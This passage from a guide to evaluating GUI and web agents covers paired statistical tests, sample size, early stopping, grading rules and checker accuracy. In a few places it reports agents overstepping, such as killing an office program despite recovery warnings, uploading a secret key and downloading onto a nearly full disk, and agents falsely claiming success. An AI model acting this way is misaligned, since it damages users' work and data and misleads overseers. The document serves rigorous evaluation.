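No formula covers kinds of tasks that are missing from the set. If all 100 tasks involve office software, the interval doesn't apply to online shopping tasks. Wrong verdicts add uncertainty that these calculations also leave out.

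### Comparing the agents task by task

By the same method, B's standard error for tasks like these is 4.6 points. If A and B had faced different sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(4.0² + 4.6²), or 6.1 points. But they faced the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A *paired* comparison makes use of this by subtracting B's result from A's on each task first. Suppose the differences look like this:

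| Passes by A minus passes by B | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| +3 | 4 |
| +2 | 6 |
| +1 | 1 |
| 0 | 75 |
| −1 | 12 |
| −2 | 2 |

Dividing by three runs turns these into differences in success rate, which average 0.03 and have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is then

SE of the difference = standard deviation of the differences / √n = 0.30 / √100 = 3.0 points,

half the unpaired figure. The 95% interval runs from −2.9 to +8.9 points. So the results fit a lead of almost nine points for A, but also one of almost three points for B.

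If the comparison is limited to these 100 tasks, only run noise matters. It is 1.7 points for A and 1.0 for B, or about 2.0 combined. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to +6.9, which is narrower but still includes zero. The evaluator therefore can't claim that A is better on these tasks or on similar ones.

Pairing requires no extra runs if both agents ran on the same tasks, and it works especially well with repeated runs. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and no pairing, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to about eight points, and using both lowers it to between two and four.

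Leaderboards usually show only total scores, and for these Wang offers a rule of thumb based on comparisons of many pairs of models. If each model ran once per task, the paired standard error is close to √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. For scores around 86% on OSWorld's 361 tasks, this is about 1.8 points, so a gap smaller than two standard errors, or about 3.6 points, could easily be chance. The top agent's 4.2-point lead over Claude Fable 5 in the August leaderboard is just above that threshold. Wang's measurements come from question sets and programming tasks, so the rule is only a rough guide for GUI agents.

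### McNemar's test, the Wilcoxon test and the bootstrap

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two standard paired tests for their repeated runs on OSWorld. *McNemar's test* needs a yes-or-no result for each task, and they asked whether the agent had passed all its runs. Tasks on which both agents get the same answer drop out. Let b be the number of tasks with a yes only for the first agent and c the number with a yes only for the second. The test statistic is

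χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

A passed 54 tasks every time and B passed 60. If 50 of these are the same tasks, b is 4 and c is 10, so χ² is 36 / 14, or about 2.6. B's greater dependability could be chance too. Because only 14 tasks separate the agents, an exact probability is better than χ² here. If each of the 14 tasks were equally likely to favour either agent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

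The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also takes account of how much the agents differ on each task. The evaluator ignores the 75 ties in the table above and ranks the other 25 tasks by the size of the difference, giving tied tasks their average rank. The 13 tasks with a difference of one pass share ranks 1 to 13 and get 7 each. The eight with a difference of two get 17.5 each, and the four with a difference of three get 23.5. The ranks of the tasks that favour A add up to

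4 × 23.5 + 6 × 17.5 + 1 × 7 = 206,

and those that favour B to 119. If the agents were equally good, each side would get about 162.5. An imbalance of this size or larger would occur about 23% of the time.

So on the same runs, McNemar's test favours B and the Wilcoxon test favours A. McNemar's test treats two passes the same as none, so it leaves out the partial successes where A does well. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues saw similar disagreements when they clarified the task instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed significantly more tasks in all three runs, but its gain on the Wilcoxon test wasn't significant. Kimi K2.5 gained significantly on the Wilcoxon test, but not in the number of tasks it passed in all three runs. An evaluator should therefore choose the test before seeing the results, based on whether users care more about average success or about success every time.

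For measures without a simple formula, such as the median number of actions or the cost per success, the evaluator can use a *bootstrap over tasks*. A program draws 100 tasks at random from the 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the measure for both agents and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program has to keep all six verdicts on a task together, since drawing from the 300 runs individually would produce the false 2.7 again. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, where the formula gives the same answer with less work. The bootstrap can't make up for a small test set, because it only resamples the existing tasks.

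### How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate the necessary size of a test before running it. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and 80% is the usual target. For a paired comparison at the 5% significance level,

number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the differences) / (true difference)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If A is really 3 points better than B, the evaluator needs 7.84 × 0.30² / 0.03², or about 784 tasks with three runs each. With all 361 OSWorld tasks, the evaluator could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.4 points or more. Miller calculates 969 questions for a different example and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000, which is well above the size of most GUI test sets.

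More runs reduce the number of tasks required, but only up to a point. Of the variance of 0.09 in the example, about 0.039 is run noise and the other 0.051 reflects tasks that really suit one agent better. These are the requirements for detecting the 3-point gap:

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,460 | about 1,460 |
| 3 | about 784 | about 2,350 |
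| 10 | about 550 | about 5,500 |
| Endlessly many | about 450 | – |

With a fixed number of runs, spreading them over as many tasks as possible always gives the smallest error in estimating average success. If each agent gets 300 runs, the standard error of the difference between two agents is 2.4 points with 300 tasks run once, 3.0 with 100 tasks run three times and 4.6 with 30 tasks run ten times.

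But good tasks are expensive to write and check. If preparing a task costs T, and one run by each agent costs R in total, the best number of runs per task is

K = √((run noise / real task differences) × (T / R)),

where the run noise is the two agents' within-task variances added together. For A and B this is 0.117 / 0.051, or about 2.3. Three runs are then the best choice if preparing a task costs about four times as much as running both agents on it once. Some repetition is necessary in any case, because the evaluator can't calculate pass^3 or separate the two variances from single runs.

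If only these 100 tasks matter, enough runs will eventually show whether the difference is real. Eleven runs of each task would give 80% power to detect a 3-point gap. For their 500 programming tasks, where total scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These run counts account only for variation between runs, so even 36 runs wouldn't show that the improvement carries over to other tasks.

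They follow a convenient approximation, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, also use:

runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (difference)².

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single programming task. Agents had to improve a program that predicts late flights, and were scored on how well the finished program ranked late flights above punctual ones. Each of three agents ran 52 times with each of two models. Scores from repeated runs of one combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six average scores. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible selections of runs.

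By the approximation, separating the agents that differed most would take 39 runs each on one model and 113 on another. These numbers are large because the agents performed so similarly. Detecting the effect of switching to a larger model would take only about 21. The study used just one task, so it also can't show which agent is better in general. An evaluator who wouldn't change their choice of agent over a 1-point gap doesn't need enough runs to detect one.

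### Using fewer tasks

A full evaluation can be expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5.4 through one set of long tasks at about $4,000, so they cut the 295 OSWorld tasks in their comparison to 50.

To choose the 50 tasks, they described each of the 295 tasks by the partial score and pass-or-fail result that each of nine agent configurations got on it. A search program then swapped tasks in and out until the pattern of scores in the subset matched the full set as closely as possible. To test the method, they left out one configuration at a time, chose tasks using the other eight, and compared the missing configuration's score on the subset with its score on all 295. They chose the smallest subset size at which the ranking of configurations stayed close to the full ranking, even with one task more or fewer. Running the 50 tasks took 15% of the time needed for the full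 set.

The ranking was accurate, with a correlation of 0.98, but the scores were less so. With 50 tasks, the method's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for random selections balanced by difficulty. But its error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51. The result at 50 was probably a little lucky, so it is safer to expect an error of around four points for a new agent.

A subset chosen with older agents may also fail to distinguish newer ones well. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five of its runs, two tasks in four runs, and the other six in none. Its average of 87.2% has a standard error of only about 0.6 points for these 50 tasks. As an estimate for similar tasks, it would have a standard error of about 4.6 points if the 50 were a random sample. Another strong agent might differ from it on only three or four tasks, too few to establish which is better.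 Aggarwal and colleagues accept that the subsets may need checking again as agents improve. The number of tasks that can be dropped also varies by test set, and they had to keep 52 of the 63 in OSWorld 2.0.

Such subsets are useful for tracking progress during development or ruling out clearly worse agents, but a final comparison between agents with similar scores needs the full set.

### Stopping early

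Evaluators can also save money by stopping once the result is clear, but checking repeatedly makes them more likely to see a significant difference by chance. Testing at the 5% level five times, after each 20% of the tasks, raises the risk of a false alarm to about 14%. *CELEUS* (2026) describes "anytime-valid" intervals as a remedy. These are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, but they remain valid however often evaluators check the results and whenever evaluators stop.

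A simpler option is to plan two checks of the results, say after 50 and 100 tasks, and require a difference of at least 2.24 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. The evaluator must fix the rule before the first run and apply it to both agents together.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the conclusion depends on the data and the prior assumptions but not on the reason for stopping. Its software stops the evaluation when the estimate is precise enough, rather than when one model is ahead. This rule is sensible with any statistical method because it keeps the evaluator from stopping at a moment that favours one agent. The tasks have to come in random order, though, because if the browser tasks come first, an evaluation that stops halfway may never reach the spreadsheet tasks.

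The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that the savings from stopping early vary with the difficulty of the decision. A 20-point lead may be clear after a few dozen tasks, but a comparison as close as the one between A and B would usually run to the end. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that a repeated evaluation may stop at a different point, which makes results harder to reproduce. A comparison that stops early because of a large lead also tends to overstate that lead.

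*EarlyEval* (2026) instead proposes stopping individual runs early and predicting their outcomes from the unfinished trajectories and earlier records of other agents. This could be unfair to a GUI agent that works differently from its predecessors. Agent A gains 18 of its successes after the 30th action, and a predictor trained on agents that rarely recover so late might predict that those runs will fail.

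### Variation between training runs

All these calculations treat the agent as fixed. That is right for someone choosing between two finished products, but not for a developer who claims that a new training method produces better agents, because training also involves chance. The same method can produce a good agent one time and a poor one the next.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, retrained Holo3-35B-A3B, a model for GUI agents, to correct specific mistakes on simulated websites, such as never clicking the "Remote" filter on a copy of the job site Indeed. They measured success by how often the model chose the right action on screenshots from new runs. Five separate training runs with the same method produced success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. Evaluating any one trained model again gave the same result, so an evaluator with only the fourth model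 would have measured 0% every time and concluded that the method doesn't work. Sahu and Pandey had drawn that conclusion in an earlier draft, after 0 successes in 14 attempts.

They then trained the model eight times on each of three separately collected sets of examples. For the Indeed filter, the choice of examples accounted for 48% of the variance. The *seed*, the number that sets the random choices during training, accounted for at most 10%, and most of the rest was unexplained variation between runs. Repeating the training with new seeds but the same examples would therefore miss much of the variance.

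Variation this large can make an improvement look like a decline. Sahu and Pandey calculate that this would happen to a real improvement of 7.7 points in 33% to 44% of comparisons based on one training run each. Telling apart two corrections whose success rates differ by 18 points would take about 46 training runs of each. These figures come mostly from one model and small sets of screenshots. The easiest correction, teaching the agent to stop when it has finished, worked almost every time. Other methods may also be much more stable, but a developer would have to train several copies to find out.

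For a claim about a training method, the variance between copies trained with that method also adds to the squared standard error, and only training more copies reduces that part of the error. If each method's copies have success rates with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference in success rate between one copy from each of two methods has a standard error of at least 7 points, even with unlimited tasks and runs.

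## Defining success and having people grade it

Every calculation so far has assumed that the verdicts are correct. Agent A succeeded in only nine more runs than agent B (204 versus 195), so ten wrong verdicts could reverse their order, and the standard errors would not show it. The evaluator therefore has to define success before the first run, and graders have to apply that definition to both agents in the same way.

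### What the agent has to achieve

The simplest criterion for success is the final state, because it lets the agent choose how to get there. It works best when it describes what the user wanted. For example, an agent can meet the criterion "The calendar shows Monday as the first day of the week, even after a restart" by using the preferences window or by changing the computer's region.

The description also has to be complete. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the evaluator checks only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route.

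How the agent reaches the end state also matters if the instruction prescribes a method or if the agent does damage along the way. XLANG Lab reviewed 216 OSWorld 2.0 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agent bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them, for instance by changing system settings or calling a website's hidden functions. One agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Even a user who doesn't care how the agent produced a report would care about losing unsaved work in another window.

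Other side effects leave the requested result intact. One agent in the same study uploaded a software project as instructed, along with a secret access key in one of its files. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 MB left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway. OSWorld 2.0 reports such damage separately from the task score, so an agent can leak a password and still get full marks. This helps researchers distinguish ability from safety, but few users would call such a run a success.

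For A and B, a run fails if the agent does harm that the user can't easily undo, such as placing a second order or exposing a password. The evaluator lists smaller side effects, such as leftover files, next to the score. Graders need to know in advance what to look for. For *RealGUINoise*, Wu and colleagues listed each task's success criteria and the unsafe actions and consequences that could occur in it.

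Impossible tasks need their own success criterion. The agent should report that the task can't be done and change nothing. An agent that refused every request would pass all of these tasks, so their results should be reported separately from those of feasible tasks.

Evaluators should decide which tasks are impossible before grading begins, because graders find this hard to judge from a trajectory. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of agents' runs on long desktop tasks. The graders agreed less often on whether a goal was feasible than on whether the agent had reached it. A task can look impossible when the option it needs is in a sub-menu that nobody has opened.

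Their guidelines also cover agents that work around an obstacle. If a required file is missing and the agent creates a new one, the goal still counts as infeasible. It counts as feasible only if the agent can get a valid replacement, such as the original file from a proper source.

### Full completion and partial credit

On long tasks, the evaluator also has to decide how much credit to give unfinished work. Suppose one agent completes five of ten tasks and makes no progress on the rest, while another does 60% of the work on all ten. The first agent scores higher on completed tasks (50% to 0%) but lower on average partial credit (50% to 60%).

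OSWorld 2.0 reports both measures. Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints on average, which are conditions on the final state, and each checkpoint has a weight. If the weights in a workflow add up to 1, then

task score = sum of the weights of the checkpoints the agent met

partial score = average task score

full-completion rate = share of workflows with a task score of exactly 1.

Papers such as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also call these two results "partial accuracy" and "binary accuracy". The table shows both for five models, two of them from *Qwen-CUA* (2026). The last column is the average score on the workflows the agent didn't finish, calculated as (partial score − full-completion rate) / (1 − full-completion rate).

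| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Score on unfinished workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 is third by partial score and last by full completion. It makes about as much progress as Opus 4.7 but finishes five or six fewer of the 108 workflows. Qwen-CUA-Max and Opus 4.8 also swap places, but their gap in full completion is less than one workflow, which is too small to be meaningful.

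Confusing completion rates with average partial scores can make progress look much larger than it is. The best model in June 2026 completed 20.6% of the workflows. Aggarwal and colleagues later measured average partial scores of 75.0% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort and 76.9% at the highest setting they tested. Comparing these scores with the June completion rate would wrongly suggest that agents became almost four times as good within months. The corresponding partial score from June is 54.8%, but even that comparison is rough because the June figure covers all 108 workflows and the later ones cover a selection of 52 tasks.

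An agent with a partial score of 76.9% might have finished about 77% of its workflows and made no progress on the rest, or it might have missed part of every workflow.

Full completion is the better measure for someone who wants to hand over a job and not look at it again. But with 27 conditions, one wrong date can make an agent fail the whole workflow. Partial credit separates agents when hardly any of them finish, and shows developers whether they are getting closer. But the weights are the evaluator's guess at what each piece of work is worth. An expense claim with every field filled in correctly may earn most of the credit, but the employee isn't reimbursed if the agent never submits it. Publishing both numbers takes little extra work. The tasks for A and B are short enough to grade as pass or fail.

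### Following the agent through subgoals

Wang and colleagues' benchmark breaks each task into *subgoals*, milestones that a grader can check one by one. In an example from their guidelines, the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the result under a new name. If it does everything except save, a check for the new file fails, just as it would if the agent had never opened the presentation. With subgoals, the evaluator can see that the agent completed three of the four.

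OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals each. Its main score counts a task only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. This difference of almost eight points doesn't isolate the effect of stricter marking, because the tasks and step limits also differ. OSWorld-Pro tasks involve an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on versions of Linux that agents rarely encounter. The step limit is 250 instead of 100.

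Counting individual subgoals changes the order again. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%, although Sol finished slightly fewer tasks (74.8%). Sol apparently missed only a few subgoals in the tasks it failed, while Opus 5 tended to leave more of a failed task undone.

Tracking subgoals also shows wasted effort that can't be seen from the end state. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but took 59 consecutive steps unrelated to the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, compared with 9.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.2 for MiniMax M3.

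But a list of subgoals assumes a particular order of work. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this restriction by comparing all its checkpoints with the final state, however the agent reached it.

### What people found when they checked

In 2025, when developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, Xue and colleagues ran six web agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. At least two annotators judged each trajectory from the instruction, the actions and the screenshots, and a third settled any conflict. These were the success rates:

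| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

The four agents near 30% are too close together to rank with one run per task. SeeAct came out in early 2024, and apart from the two leaders, agents released over the next year showed little visible improvement over it. The two leaders did well on easy tasks (90.4% for Claude 3.7 and 83.1% for Operator) but much worse on longer ones.

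Human grading explains only part of the drop from 90%. The tasks were also harder and left less room for the search-engine shortcut. Grading still mattered, because WebVoyager's model judge reads the agent's final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that it often accepted things the agent had made up. The comparison among the six agents is also flawed, because SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E were limited to 25 steps and Claude 3.7 to 50. A higher limit for those three might have narrowed the gap, though probably not by 26 points.

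Zhang and colleagues checked their smartphone runs by hand for a similar reason. Their agent's "reflection" module, which reviews progress and decides whether the task is complete, sometimes marked a run as successful when the agent had done only part of the work or had hallucinated the result. For example, when a task involved emailing photos or sending a message after a call, the agent often failed to press the final "send" button. So the team reviewed the screenshots, actions and model outputs of all 300 runs and counted 91 successes.

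They don't mention a second grader for the check. A single careful grader will catch most false reports of success, but one set of verdicts doesn't show how often that grader was wrong.

### A grading procedure for A and B

The evaluator starts with written rules. Each task needs a sentence or two on the required end state, and the rules also need examples of runs that only just pass or only just fail, since those are the ones graders will argue about. Xue and colleagues wrote a useful set for shopping and search tasks, originally as instructions for a model judge:

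| What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Filtered for $2,000 to $2,500 when the task said $1,500 to $2,500 | Fail |
| Chose "2+ beds" when the task said exactly two | Fail |
| Set every filter correctly, but the site found no match | Pass |
| Picked the cheapest item without sorting, on a page that already showed all the items | Pass |
| Typed all the requirements into the search box instead of using the filters | Fail |

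People could reasonably disagree with the last rule. The reason for it is that a text search can't guarantee that every result meets the requirements, but a user who gets a suitable item has no reason to complain. Either rule works if the graders apply it to both agents.

Graders should see the instruction, all the screenshots, the actions and the final state of the machine. They need all the screenshots because the last one may no longer show which filters the agent set. If the result is a file, screenshots aren't enough, so graders should also be able to open the saved document or check the calendar after a restart. Wang and colleagues drew each action on its screenshot because graders can't easily tell from pixel coordinates where a click landed.

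Graders should not know which agent produced a run, because they may give a favourite the benefit of the doubt, so the evaluator replaces the agents' names with random codes. The agent's own claim of success should also be hidden, because agents often claim success after failing. If the task was to find information, the grader needs to see the agent's answer, but not its assurance that it has checked everything. Concealment is unlikely to be perfect, because graders may learn to recognise an agent by its habits, such as opening a terminal in every run.

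A practice round shows whether the grading rules work. The graders judge perhaps 20 runs by a third agent, compare their verdicts and discuss the differences, and the evaluator rewrites any rule that caused confusion. The rules then stay fixed unless a problem forces a change, in which case the graders must regrade every affected run for both agents. Wang and colleagues had their graders label two sample tasks and checked the labels against reference answers before letting the graders start.

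Two people then grade each run without seeing each other's verdicts. Wang and colleagues moved to independent labelling after first planning for an experienced reviewer to read and comment on each grader's work. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes but struggled to give complete feedback on such long records, so the team had them label the whole run before seeing the grader's labels. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the task went back for rework.

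The same two people should grade all six runs of a task, three by agent A and three by agent B, in random order, so that an unusually strict grader affects both agents equally.

When the two graders disagree, a third person decides, using the same evidence and rules but without seeing the earlier verdicts. It also helps to mix in some runs that the graders agreed on. Otherwise the third grader knows that every run is contested and may search for a hidden fault in each.

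Graders also need an "evidence insufficient" label. Without one, they have to guess when they can't tell whether a run succeeded, and readers can't distinguish the guess from any other verdict. Dong and colleagues used such a label for 5 of the 150 runs in their audit of failed runs. The evaluator should first try to settle these cases from the saved machine state. If some remain unresolved, the evaluator can report the score as a range, counting them as failures at the low end and as successes at the high end. Dropping them would favour whichever agent leaves less evidence of its failures.

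Finally, the evaluator publishes the rules, the trajectories and every grader's verdicts, after removing any private data. Readers who disagree with a rule can then recalculate the scores. They may also find mistakes that all the graders missed.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

In the comparison of A and B, the saved machine states provided enough evidence for a yes-or-no verdict on all 600 runs. The two graders' verdicts look like this:

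| | Grader 2 passes | Grader 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 passes | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| Grader 1 fails | 18 | 182 | 200 |
| Total | 388 | 212 | 600 |

They agreed on 370 + 182 = 552 runs, or 92%. That sounds high, but two people who assigned verdicts at random would also agree on many runs, simply because both pass about two thirds of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Grader 1 passes 400 of 600 runs and grader 2 passes 388, so the agreement expected by chance is

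(400/600 × 388/600) + (200/600 × 212/600) = 0.431 + 0.118 = 0.549.

Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the graders actually covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549) ≈ 0.82.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues call values above 0.8 excellent. Their graders reached kappas of 0.99 on which subgoal a step was meant to achieve, 0.94 on whether the step completed it, 0.87 on whether the step made progress, and 0.85 on whether the subgoal was feasible.

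Kappa depends heavily on how often the agents succeed. If both graders passed 95% of runs and still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa only 0.16. The graders would be no more careless than before, but there would be few failures to test whether they can recognise one. Publishing the four counts in the table avoids this problem, because readers can calculate percentage agreement or kappa from them.

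The counts also show whether one grader is more lenient. Grader 1 passed 30 runs that grader 2 failed, and the reverse happened 18 times. McNemar's test gives (30 − 18)² / 48 = 3.0, which is below the threshold of 3.84, so the imbalance could be due to chance. If the split is clearly lopsided, the evaluator should look for a rule that the two graders interpret differently.

### What the tie-breaker adds

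The tie-breaker passes 29 of the 48 disputed runs. With the 370 runs that both graders passed, this makes 399 successes, 204 for A and 195 for B. The tie-breaker must not know which agent produced each run, because the 48 disputed runs are more than five times A's lead.

For a yes-or-no verdict, this procedure gives the same result as a majority vote among three graders, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. The evaluator collects 1,248 verdicts instead of 1,800. With more than two labels, the equivalence no longer holds, because the three graders may each choose a different one. The evaluator then needs a rule for that case, such as counting the run as unresolved.

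The rate of disagreement also gives an idea of how many verdicts are wrong. Suppose each grader makes a mistake on a share e of the runs, independently of the other and equally often on successes and failures. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

2e(1 − e) = 0.08, which gives e ≈ 0.042.

A single grader would therefore misjudge about 4.2% of the runs, or 25 out of 600. After tie-breaking, a verdict is wrong if both graders made the same mistake or if they disagreed and the tie-breaker chose the wrong side:

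e² + 0.08e ≈ 0.0017 + 0.0033 ≈ 0.005.

That is 0.5%, or about three runs.

This estimate is optimistic because disputed runs tend to be the difficult ones. If the tie-breaker gets 20% of these runs wrong instead of 4.2%, about 11 of the 600 final verdicts will be wrong, which is still less than half as many as with a single grader.

Errors that graders share are a bigger worry. Suppose both graders have only the screenshots and pass 12 runs in which the agent never saved the calendar change. Agreement and kappa stay high, and the tie-breaker never reviews those runs. If most of them belong to one agent, they could decide the comparison. A vague rule can have the same effect if all the graders misread it the same way.

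Adding graders doesn't help if they all look at the same incomplete evidence. It helps to give them access to the final state, and to check more closely a random sample of the runs on which they agreed. But even if a careful check of 60 such runs finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs checked). Among 552 runs, that would be about 28 wrong verdicts, three times A's lead.

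### Tie-breaking or discussion

Graders can also resolve disagreements through discussion. In Wu and colleagues' *RealGUINoise*, several people cross-checked the success criteria and the lists of unsafe actions, and discussed any disagreements until they resolved them.

The one advantage of discussion is that it can correct slips, which cause many disagreements. One grader may only have to point to, say, screenshot 43, where the agent clicked "Cancel". If discussion always led to the right answer, the only mistakes left would be those that both graders had made, in about one run in 600, which is fewer than tie-breaking would leave.

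But the more confident or senior person may simply prevail. If the pair settled on the wrong verdict half the time, the overall error rate would be e² + 0.08/2, which is again 4.2%, so adding the second grader would not have reduced it. Under the same assumptions, discussion beats tie-breaking only if the pair gets fewer than about 4% of disputed runs wrong.

No study seems to have compared the two methods on GUI agents' trajectories, so the choice depends on these arguments. Discussion is suited to the period before the evaluation, when the graders are writing rules and judging practice runs, because they need to reach a common understanding. For the verdicts, tie-breaking is easier to document and harder for one person to dominate. The graders can still discuss disputed runs after the tie-breaker has decided, and note any weaknesses in the rules for the next evaluation.

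### Cost, fatigue and long trajectories

If a grader needs five minutes for each run, grading all 600 once takes 50 hours. Two graders and a tie-breaker need 104 hours, and having three people grade every run would take 150. An evaluator who doesn't have 104 hours could have one person grade everything and a second grade a random 150 runs. This would estimate the error rate but wouldn't correct most of the mistakes.

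Detailed labels take far more time than simple verdicts. Wang and colleagues' graders spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task, because they had to answer up to four questions about every step and the runs averaged 55 steps. The whole project took more than 5,000 hours. For most comparisons, it makes sense to collect a simple verdict on every run and label individual steps only in a sample of failures.

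The length of a run also affects how accurately people grade it. Operator often took more than 100 screenshots on a task in Online-Mind2Web, and a tired grader will be tempted to skip to the end. This affects failed runs most, because for Operator, Claude 3.7 and Browser Use they had nearly twice as many steps as successful ones. If one agent takes more steps than the other, its runs will also get less attention per screenshot.

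A checklist of the task's requirements makes long runs easier to judge. For a task such as "find the cheapest two-bedroom flat under $2,500 that allows dogs", the grader writes down the number of the screenshot that proves each requirement. If an entry is blank, the grader has to go back through the run and look for the evidence. The tie-breaker can use the same checklist without seeing the first two graders' entries.

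Short sessions and a random mix of both agents' runs keep grader fatigue from mainly affecting one agent's results. The evaluator can also include about 20 runs twice, some days apart. A grader who gives the same run different verdicts is either tired or unsure of the rules. It also helps to record grading times, since nobody can properly check 100 screenshots in 30 seconds. Wang and colleagues monitored working times and repeated patterns in the labels to make sure that their graders weren't handing the job to a language model.

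## Checking programs and model judges against people

Having people grade all 600 runs takes about 104 hours, so many evaluators use a checker or a model judge instead. Both are much faster but make mistakes. If they misjudge one agent more often than the other, the worse agent can get the higher score. The evaluator can check for this by having people grade a sample of the same runs, and then use their verdicts to correct the scores.

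### How checkers reach a verdict

A checker reads some part of the finished run and compares it with what the task's author expected. The five benchmarks that Dong and colleagues examined use several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Example | How a valid result might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Files and settings | OSWorld's checkers inspect saved documents and program settings | The agent got the same effect through another setting |
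| Database records | WorkArena's checkers read fields in ServiceNow, a platform for office work | The agent also filled in a harmless optional field |
| Page address or content | WebArena's checkers can compare the final web address | The same page has a second address |
| Answer text | AssistantBench's checkers compare the answer with a reference | The agent worded the right answer differently |

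A good checker gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it accepts only the outcomes its author thought of. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a WebArena task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names the right park in a full sentence fails, because the checker accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park".

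To find out how common such mistakes are, they collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, covering five sets of web tasks, and had six experts review them. Two measures describe how well a checker or judge matches such expert verdicts:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly successful runs that it passes.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly failed runs that it fails.

The benchmarks' own checkers had a sensitivity of only 55.9%, so they rejected almost half of the successful runs. The experts also judged that 16.2% of the runs the checkers passed had failed.

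These errors affected some agents more than others. Here are the success rates on WebArena, in percent, according to the experts, the checkers and a model judge built on GPT-4o:

| Agent's model | Experts | Checkers | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

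GPT-4o scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL when experts judged the outcomes, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher with both the checkers and the model judge. With at most 100 tasks per agent, Qwen2.5-VL's leads amount to only a few tasks. Claude led Qwen2.5-VL by 22 points in the experts' scoring but by about one point in the checkers'.

### The audit of 150 failed runs

The July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues, which found that 15.3% of recorded failures were wrong, took 93 of its 150 runs from the *AgentRewardBench* collection and the other 57 from OSWorld. The results differ between benchmarks:

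| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Wrong rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate of wrong verdicts, but for different reasons. WebArena's answer matching rejected correct answers. In one case, an agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book among a forum's top ten posts about books. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where search engines had stopped working or blocked them. Rewriting the checker can fix the first problem, but the second requires a different task or environment.

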